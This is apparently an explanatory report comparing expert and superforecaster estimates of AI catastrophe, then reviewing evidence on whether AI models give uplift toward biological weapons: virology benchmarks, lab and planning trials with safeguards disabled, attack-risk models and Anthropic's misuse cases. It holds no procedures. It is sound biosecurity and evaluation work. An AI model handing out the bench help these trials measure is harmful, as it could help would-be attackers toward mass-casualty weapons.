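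The harm in the Delphi study also did not have to come from a single event, so experts could add up small losses. According to MIT FutureTech, they judged how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a given risk over five years, and had to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. One panellist treated $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently by dividing $100 billion by five, and judged that cyberattacks involving AI already caused far more than that. Under LEAP's cybercrime forecasts, the losses that victims report to the FBI from 2026 onwards would pass a combined $100 billion during 2029, even with slow AI progress. AI would be responsible for only part of that total, but an expert who added up losses this way would be judging a very different kind of harm from a colleague who had an engineered plague in mind.

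The gap is wider still because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If eight out of ten experts gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe, and the other two gave it 98% because they believed losses had already passed the threshold, the mean would be 21.2% and the median 2%. Saeri and colleagues found a somewhat similar split in their Delphi panel, where experts' overall severity scores clustered around the middle of the scale but their views on the chance of a catastrophe diverged sharply. A mean gives weight to a worried minority that may be right, but it shouldn't be read as what a typical expert believes.

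The scenarios also differ. Business as usual rules out new safety measures, so the 12% figures are probably closer to what the panel expected. LEAP fixed the speed of AI progress and let forecasters assume whatever response to the danger they thought likely. Someone who thought slow and rapid progress equally likely, with nothing in between, would average the two LEAP figures for 2030 to get about 0.5%.

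Finally, the two projects recruited different people. The Delphi team invited 826 experts by email or through colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered. People who volunteer for a long survey may be more worried about AI risk than experts who don't, and each panellist rated only the risks in their own field, which they may take especially seriously. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that their panellists are specialists without a proven forecasting record, and that in past studies such specialists have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

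LEAP's smaller harm event has the same $100 billion financial test, so it can be used to check roughly how much the threshold matters. Multiplying the experts' 62% by their one-in-four chance of an early date gives about 16% by 2031. This is close to the Delphi figures, so the threshold seems to explain most of the gap. The Delphi panel is still more pessimistic after allowing for the threshold, because it gave more than 20% to each of two separate risks, while LEAP's 16% covers every AI cause and requires only 50 deaths.

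Adding up the Delphi study's figures would make it look even more pessimistic. Eighteen risks at 10% each come to 180%, which is impossible for a probability. Treating the risks as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the study doesn't support that figure. The experts never estimated it, and Saeri and colleagues point out that the catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The weapons and dangerous capabilities categories also overlap, so combining the figures would count some catastrophes twice.

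### Where biology and chips went

This overlap makes the study a poor guide to the risk of biological misuse. The weapons category includes malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it covers everyone from national weapons programmes to lone criminals with an off-the-shelf chatbot. A panellist who gave it 20% may have been thinking about a pandemic or about ransomware. The panellists' published comments on this category are mostly about cyberattacks, while some of the clearest remarks about biology appear under dangerous capabilities. Splitting the category would have lengthened an already long questionnaire, but without a split, readers can't tell from the results where biology ranks.

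MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's summary page, defines all 24 risks, which range from discrimination and loss of privacy to environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. None of them is a war over chips. The closest is competitive dynamics, which mentions a race between "state-like actors", but the harm it describes is the release of unsafe and error-prone systems. "Multi-agent risks" includes conflict, but between AI systems. One panellist wrote under competitive dynamics that the race might worsen geopolitical tensions, and another mentioned conflict over AI and chips in a comment on loss of consensus reality.

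The study's vulnerability ratings suggest that this kind of war figured little in the experts' answers. Experts rated how vulnerable seven groups were to the 24 risks. They rated AI's users and the wider public as most vulnerable, and they held developers of general-purpose AI and governments most responsible for addressing the risks. They rated infrastructure providers, the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data, as least vulnerable. Those companies could hardly have received the lowest rating if the list had included a war that cut off the supply of new chips.

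Other forecasters do consider such a war when the question is broad enough to include it. Samotsvety's forecasts covered any event that kills more than a million people, and one member named China and Taiwan as the most likely source of a war on that scale. The absence of a chip war from the Delphi ranking is therefore not evidence of how serious experts think it is.

### Company leaders and national security practitioners

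People who run AI companies are less divided than the Delphi panel. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that it had privately asked almost every AI leader and architect which AI risk worried them most, and almost all named a deadly pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop. The month before, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta had made a similar point publicly by signing an open letter on AI-derived bioweapons.

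LEAP's forecasters put the deliberate use of AI as a weapon, the category that would include such an attack, near the bottom of their list of causes. This doesn't contradict the company leaders' answer, because the questions were different. The forecasters named likely causes of the smaller kind of harm event, which faulty software in a power grid or hospital could cause by accident, while the company leaders named what they feared most. Axios says that a pandemic of this kind isn't likely. An unlikely pandemic could still account for most of the expected deaths, but neither answer includes the probabilities and death tolls needed to tell.

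Private conversations with journalists are also weak evidence of what a whole profession thinks. Axios doesn't say how many people it asked, and leaders who talk to the same advisers and read the same internal tests may well share the same fear. However, they see unreleased models before anyone else. Axios supports their view with the Delphi study's two figures of 12%, noting that the top-ranked category includes help with biological weapons. The category also includes ransomware, and the study has no separate figure for a pathogen.

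People with experience in government rank the dangers differently again. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, conducted from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Many had worked at the US defence or state departments. The institute ran the project with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adversaries' misuse of AI came first among threats to US national security, with 72% of respondents placing it in their top three, and automated disinformation came second. Of the respondents, 64% were very or extremely concerned that AI makes it harder to keep useful biological research from being used for harm, compared with 41% for chemistry.

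This survey did ask about conflict between the great powers, and 54% of respondents expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. The military danger they ranked highest was that AI would speed up decisions until human commanders could no longer keep up. For nuclear command systems, 62% chose false or ambiguous warnings from AI as a top risk, and 62% chose people's tendency to trust the machine under time pressure. Most respondents to the open questions feared a mistaken nuclear launch more than a deliberate attack. These are structural worries in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense. The 54% cannot be compared with the Delphi study's 21%, because it is the share of respondents who expect the risk to grow by any amount. Someone who expects it to grow from 1% to 1.1% counts as much as someone who expects it to double.

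The same caution applies to the survey's other headline figures. A third of respondents expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years. Two-fifths saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050, so the typical respondent probably put the chance below 5%. That is no more pessimistic than LEAP's experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe about 80 times larger by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid. Even so, 61% of respondents who gave both a risk estimate and an acceptable level of risk put the risk at or above that level.

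### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had already asked many of these questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The 169 participants (89 superforecasters and 80 experts) forecast individually, then worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as LEAP later did. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. The AI experts gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same years.

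The experts' figures for 2050 and 2100 are close to the 5% and 10% that LEAP's experts gave in 2026 for rapid progress. The panels differ, so this similarity does not prove that opinions have stayed the same. It suggests that four years of new models have changed experts' long-run estimates less than the choice of threshold does.

The tournament's forecasts also show the ranking changing with the severity threshold. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and leave billions alive, whereas a hostile AI that had killed that many might go on killing.

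Biological risks ranked last of the three for both catastrophe and extinction in every group of participants. Williams, who covered this part of the tournament with the institute, gives reasons for caution about this result. The organisers kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament because they feared that detailed discussion might give someone harmful ideas. Participants answered those questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons or debate. Only 14 biological risk experts answered the first survey, and seven answered the last. The organisers had also found some of their experts through groups that work on existential risk.

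The organisers also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. The organisers then asked them to divide $50 billion among the risks in an imagined world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. The superforecasters' final answers to this question put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as underfunded.

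By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so the results give no general reason to prefer one group's ranking. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all, and that language models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. LEAP's experts think rapid progress multiplies the long-run risk about fivefold, so the superforecasters' 2.13% may have been low partly because they expected weaker AI.

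## Can AI help someone make a biological weapon?

Language models now answer written questions about virology much better than most virologists. It is harder to tell whether they would help someone in a laboratory, because nearly all the tests are done on paper or on a computer. The largest published laboratory trial compared novices with and without AI in the summer of 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

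### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

The best-known benchmark in this area is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, helped to develop. Its questions cover practical problems in laboratory work with viruses, and some include images. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns full credit only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Even with four statements there are 16 possible selections, so a guess is unlikely to be right.

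*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists in 2025, even within their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI or a colleague's help. Later scores come from Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of each new Claude model.

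| Who answered | VCT score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts with the internet | 22.2% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 48.3% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 57.4% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 alone (updated version of the test) | 58% | Anthropic |

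As long as models scored below experts, companies could use results like these to argue that the danger was low. One of the senior researchers on the 2025 laboratory trial points out in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that this argument no longer works. But a high score doesn't prove that the danger is high. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that experts write the questions in technical language. A novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask, or notice when the answer is wrong. A written test also doesn't measure whether someone has the manual skill, can use unfamiliar equipment, or can keep a procedure going for days.

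Real laboratory work is also messier than most test questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* describes a new benchmark of 100 routine tasks. The company built it because tests based on figures from scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that scientists deal with every day. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agent met 41% of the grading criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use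 AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the 2025 trial to test whether AI could help novices do the physical work. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The filters that normally catch dangerous requests were switched off.

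Over eight weeks, the participants could use a fully equipped laboratory in 39 four-hour sessions. They used a harmless stand-in to work on five tasks that together resembled the production of a virus. Staff gave them safety training and told them what to achieve, but not how. The assessors did not know which participants had used AI. Before the trial began, the researchers had registered their main measure of success, which was completing all three core tasks.

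Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI hurt performance, but the AI group did much worse than specialists and superforecasters had expected. They had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it.

The AI group appeared to make more partial progress. It had a higher success rate than the internet group on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was on a basic task, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group completed. That difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, but among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. AI users also finished that task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps,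 the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered novices, to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result, since the researchers chose it after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks.

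The low completion rate also meant the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the improvement. The result is good evidence against the very large effect forecasters expected, but weak evidence against a modest one.

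Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can be the easiest way to explain a lab problem. Yet people who used AI more did no better on the basic task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to see the models as less helpful, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

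The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could not ask anyone for help online or work outside the sessions. An attacker might also be far more determined than someone paid by the hour.

### Why the AI group did so badly

The original results suggested that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle in one of the core tasks. Participants could make the first choices in that task entirely on a computer, but then had to do lab work. In the AI group, 60 people got as far as requesting supplies, and 56 of them appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task.

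In November 2026 researchers from SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, published a reanalysis based on the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, explains that many of the 56 had requested wrong items as well as the right ones, and some then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 participants were using a combination that could not work, and another four had the right combination but the wrong method. Only 29 had made all the right computational choices, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count.

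The models often gave incorrect advice, which caused much of the failure. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right choices, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task, twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable or careful than the rest. It also covers only one task, and anyone who passed would still have had to complete the other core tasks.

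Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift. That seems likely for the parts of the work that depend on information, but better advice would not remove the physical difficulties. The size of the gain is therefore hard to predict without another trial.

### What novices can do on a computer

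AI helps novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and worked either always with AI or always without it.

AI had a large effect on novices' accuracy. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. The paper's summary gives the increase as 4.16 times, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the share of correct answers. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, although the experts had less time than some of the novices.

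AI made little difference on one set of problems, for which the researchers had given all the novices the key scientific paper. Novices without AI scored 58%, and those with AI scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI would have helped mainly by finding that information. On many other problems, the best model working alone did better than a novice using several models, so the novices' involvement sometimes made the results worse. Almost 90% of the AI users showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards.

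Studies in which people plan an attack have had less alarming results. In an early one, published by RAND in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The RAND study used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

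Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger study for Amazon, with 527 participants who had limited scientific training. Of these, 139 planned biological attacks and the rest planned chemical, radiological or nuclear ones. Some used a new model from the start, some used only the internet, and some started with the internet and revised their plan with the model a day later. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which ones were made with AI.

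The model helped least in biology, where it gave no "material uplift". Only the radiological plans met the study's test for material uplift. To pass, an improvement had to be statistically significant and equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who planned with AI from the start and for those who used it to revise. This strict test guards against false alarms, but it can also miss a smaller real benefit. The graders thought the model's teaching reached expert level in 19% of the biology cases, which evidently was not enough to make the plans much better.

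The result of any such study depends on what the researchers compare AI with. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared the company's new model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, instead of with the internet alone. That is a reasonable way to estimate what releasing one more model would add, though the trial was too small to give a statistically significant answer. If every developer used this comparison, each new model might seem to add very little even as the total help from AI kept growing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring uplift against the tools available in 2023.

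### Trials with PhD biologists

Few companies have published controlled trials of this kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, although OpenAI had run one with GPT-4 early in 2024. Anthropic's trial had only 8 to 10 people in each group.

Anthropic's later trials are still small, but the participants have more training. For the Mythos Preview system card, the company gave PhD-level biologists with no background in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a complete procedure for difficult laboratory work with a virus. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Twelve people used a version of Mythos Preview without its safeguards, ten used the older Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

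Procedures written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. They were significantly better than those from the internet group, but even the best had two critical errors, so none would have worked as written. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result. The model also wrote five procedures by itself, which averaged 4.0 errors, so the biologists' training added little.

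These differences are rough. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using the newer Opus 4.6. The earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may explain some of the gap, and with ten people in each group, chance could explain much of the rest. In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

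In June 2026 Anthropic reported a more worrying result for Mythos 5. It gave a defensive problem in plant biology to six teams, each with one biologist and one expert in using AI. Only three of the biologists were specialists in the subject. Two of the non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, which suggests that the model made up for their missing knowledge. The teams did the work in 16 hours. The graders estimated that it would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, but no team worked without AI to test that estimate. In a separate exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan an attack, and every plan had critical gaps.

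When Anthropic ran a similar defensive exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better. The graders still could not reliably tell the specialist teams from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Each exercise had only five or six teams, so the change in which group did better means little. Both results suggest that AI can close much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist, at least in written work.

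Anthropic designed these tests of its own products, chose the thresholds and interpreted the results. MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's conclusions about Mythos 5.1, called for independent risk assessments, more trials with people and new tests developed with outside organisations.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people find the laboratory results reassuring because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill and judgement gained from experience and hard to write down. If making a biological weapon depends on it, a model that only gives written advice can give only limited help. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card supports part of this argument. It warns that there is a large gap between having even a perfect written procedure and being able to carry it out, and that the work is difficult even for experts.

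Jia, Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and learn to follow a whole procedure in weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and diagnosing a problem that nobody has documented takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Those skills are common. US universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

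The disagreement is therefore largely about which skills an attacker would need. The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Its organisers expected the basic task to be hard because people normally learn the techniques from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it without one. However, very few novices completed all the core tasks. According to the reanalysis, many of the failures came from wrong information, which better models can correct, and this complicates the sceptics' case. Degree statistics are weaker evidence for the other side, since students usually have teachers and working laboratories.

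Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further than Jia and colleagues, arguing that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge and that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. Their evidence includes the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to make an explosive. The case shows how much a determined person can learn alone, but it involved chemistry rather than virology. They also present conversations in which three of the 2024 models gave accurate technical guidance, which shows that the models could help people who knew what to ask. A year later, the novices in the Active Site trial often received bad advice from newer models.

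### Novices or trained people?

Most trials have studied novices because there are so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one adult in a million would attempt a mass killing with a pathogen if it seemed possible. In a country with 300 million adults and 200,000 biology PhDs, 300 people would make an attempt, and there would be about a 20% chance that any of them had a biology PhD. Novices would still be the larger danger even if a PhD made success 100 times as likely.

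The calculation changes if the novices have almost no chance of success, even with AI. It also assumes that the wish to cause harm is unrelated to training, but past attackers were often not novices. The sender of the anthrax letters was apparently an expert, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees in science.

Trained people can also get more out of the same model. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge its recommendations were more likely to catch its errors, while others carried them forward. Experts also gained more in OpenAI's 2024 trial, where GPT-4 raised the accuracy of 50 PhD-level experts by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of 50 students by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. If experts benefit first, a policy triggered only when novices succeed in a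 trial will come too late.

Experts who already know how to do something have less to gain from AI help. The greatest concern may be people in between, such as a biologist who is competent in one field but lacks a particular skill from another. The experts who tested Mythos Preview thought it helped most where they knew least, although one warned that people are also worst at spotting errors outside their own field. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on new biological weapons and materially improve its chances. This finding is more serious than any from the novice trials, but it rests on the company's judgement and a few small exercises.

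### What no trial has tested

No published trial has measured how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. The trials with PhD biologists graded written work, and the large laboratory trial admitted only novices. No one has published a laboratory trial of similar size using 2026 models. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, and Anthropic is supporting longer studies of laboratory skill.

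Teams of experts trying to design something new would be harder still to study. According to METR's essay, they are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define without an established procedure to compare their work with. Nobody can ethically test a complete attack, from obtaining materials to using the weapon, so researchers will always have to infer the overall effect from harmless substitutes and separate steps. How much AI changes the odds of an actual attack also depends on people's intentions and on defences outside the laboratory.

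Speed is another problem. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to organise and run, and the companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. The METR essay proposes large trials at least every six months, with benchmarks to track new models in between. Finding people who can run a trial like this well is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark cost.

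## How likely is an AI-assisted biological attack, and what lowers the odds?

Nobody has used AI to cause an epidemic, so forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate the odds. They instead estimate how many people might try, how many of them could succeed and what might stop them. Their median estimates of the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people are well below 1% a year, rising to between 1% and 2% if AI becomes much more useful to attackers. Forecasters disagree enormously, but the median expert thinks defences could remove most of the added risk.

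### From capability to catastrophe

A capable model leads to an epidemic only if someone wants to cause one, can make a suitable pathogen, and avoids detection until its release, and the pathogen then spreads faster than health authorities can contain it. The probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Halving any one of these probabilities halves the product, so defenders can concentrate on whichever step is easiest to block.

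Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, used a chain like this to make an estimate for GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. The estimate covers only lone attackers, defined as one to five people not acting for a state or terrorist organisation. An outbreak counts as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI helps attackers draw up workable plans and raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus. Arrows in the table mark figures that change between the two.

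| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles, including detection | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| People per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
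| Chance of an attack per year (the rows above multiplied) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.2% → 4.4% | 0.07% → 1.3% |

The bottom row adds up to about a 0.9% chance of an attack each year at baseline and 7% with AI. Righetti thinks that about one attack in five would grow into an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is roughly 0.2% at baseline and 1.4% with AI. The report's own figures are a little lower, at 0.15% and 1.0%, because they are medians from many simulations that varied every input. With AI, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year.

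At baseline, biology PhDs account for about 70% of the risk of an attack, although they are a tiny minority of the people in the model. With AI, science and engineering graduates account for more than 60%. But this shift depends on an improvement that the Active Site trial did not find.

AI would also have to help attackers succeed quickly. Righetti estimates that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the length of the work doubles, so only 8% of those who put in a month would still be trying after a year. A model that helped only the most persistent people would add much less risk than one that let ordinary graduates succeed within a few months.

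The number of people who want to cause an epidemic is especially hard to estimate. Righetti found about two attackers with science degrees in a three-decade period who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. Public records probably miss some attempts. They show only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, yet some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year probably intend to use it. The estimated risk is proportional to the number of would-be attackers, so ten times as many would mean ten times the risk.

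Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, and from 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their own estimates had medians of 0.6% a year and 8,000 expected deaths. All these figures leave out states, large terrorist groups, and weapons that do not cause epidemics, such as anthrax, so they understate the total biological risk.

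### What the experts forecast in 2025

The largest survey on the question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The researchers then asked how each of 13 possible AI capabilities would change the forecast. If AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some other capabilities had effects of a similar size, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

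These small yearly figures add up. If the risk stays the same every year, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is:

at 0.3% a year: 1 − 0.997¹⁰ ≈ 3%

at 1.5% a year: 1 − 0.985¹⁰ ≈ 14%

The minimum number of extra expected deaths is the increase in probability multiplied by the smallest death toll that counts:

(0.015 − 0.003) × 100,000 = 1,200 deaths a year

The true figure would be higher, since some epidemics would kill far more than 100,000 people. If an epidemic killed 2.5 million, Righetti's central estimate for one started by a lone attacker, the figure would be 30,000 a year.

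Most of the panel thought AI would reach that level on the virology test after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025. The institute thought AI could probably already do well on long written questions about biological threats too, which was another of the listed capabilities.

The risk is not necessarily 1.5% a year now. The experts may have imagined that any AI able to pass the test would also be much better at everything else an attacker needs. A later survey by the same institute, after o3 had passed, again produced a median of 0.3% for 2028. The participants and the exact question were different, so the results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that forecasters did not think the danger had increased fivefold when a real model scored highly on a written test.

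### How the laboratory trial changed the forecasts

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the later survey, which accompanied the Active Site trial. In it, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the trial's results and estimated the risk of a large outbreak. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results. An outbreak counted if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. "Human-caused" covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, so the 0.3% is not purely a forecast of terrorism.

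The AI group's disappointing performance only slightly changed these estimates. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of forecasts spanned a 200-fold range, from 0.005% to 1%. Knowing the results and each other's forecasts brought people's estimates closer together.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a stronger trial result would change the forecast. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast for the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would roughly double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the AI group succeeded, the forecast would reach 1.3%.

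The risk rises less than the uplift, possibly because novices account for only part of the risk. If they were responsible for a quarter of the baseline risk, making them five times as successful would double the total, because the danger from experts, states and accidents would stay the same.

The forecasters did not expect a fivefold uplift soon. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the study were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held the novices back. Forecasters have been wrong in both directions, since AI passed the virology test years earlier than they predicted but helped less in the laboratory than they expected.

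### Why did earlier groups fail?

Sceptics point out that groups with far more money than a lone attacker have tried and failed to carry out biological attacks. Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists among its members and, by one estimate that Righetti cites, spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It failed with several biological agents before turning to the nerve gas sarin, plausibly in part because it could not keep its equipment sterile. A study cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* found that biological agents account for only 0.02% of all recorded terrorist attacks.

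Motives help explain why biological attacks are so rare. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, and bombs can bring it with much less effort. An epidemic would also endanger their own supporters, and Righetti notes that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards weapons that do not spread from person to person. AI advice would not remove either reason for choosing other weapons.

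Still, past failures are better evidence about the baseline than about the effect of AI. If Aum Shinrikyo failed because its members made technical mistakes, good advice might have corrected some of those mistakes, and laboratory methods have become easier since the 1990s. Difficulty also discourages people from trying, so more could try if the work became easier. This is why, in the AI scenario, Righetti doubles the share of non-PhDs who would try. Lone attackers may also worry less than organisations about harming their own side.

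In a database of attempts by terrorists and other non-state groups to obtain unconventional weapons, 26 of the 130 biological attempts succeeded. Few of these involved anything like an engineered virus, and the records probably miss many failures. The sceptics' evidence therefore supports a low starting estimate, such as 0.15% or 0.3%, but it cannot show that the risk will stay that low as AI improves.

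### What Anthropic has seen

AI companies can also check users' requests for signs of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that might also help a weapons programme. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform.

| Research | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
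|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, with work planned at a military institute | Editing research documents, and writing code for the platform the researchers used | Blocked the original grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Data analysis, study planning and editing | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it, since the study aimed to weaken the virus |
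| Animal venoms as a source of painkillers and other drugs | A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | Largely let it through |
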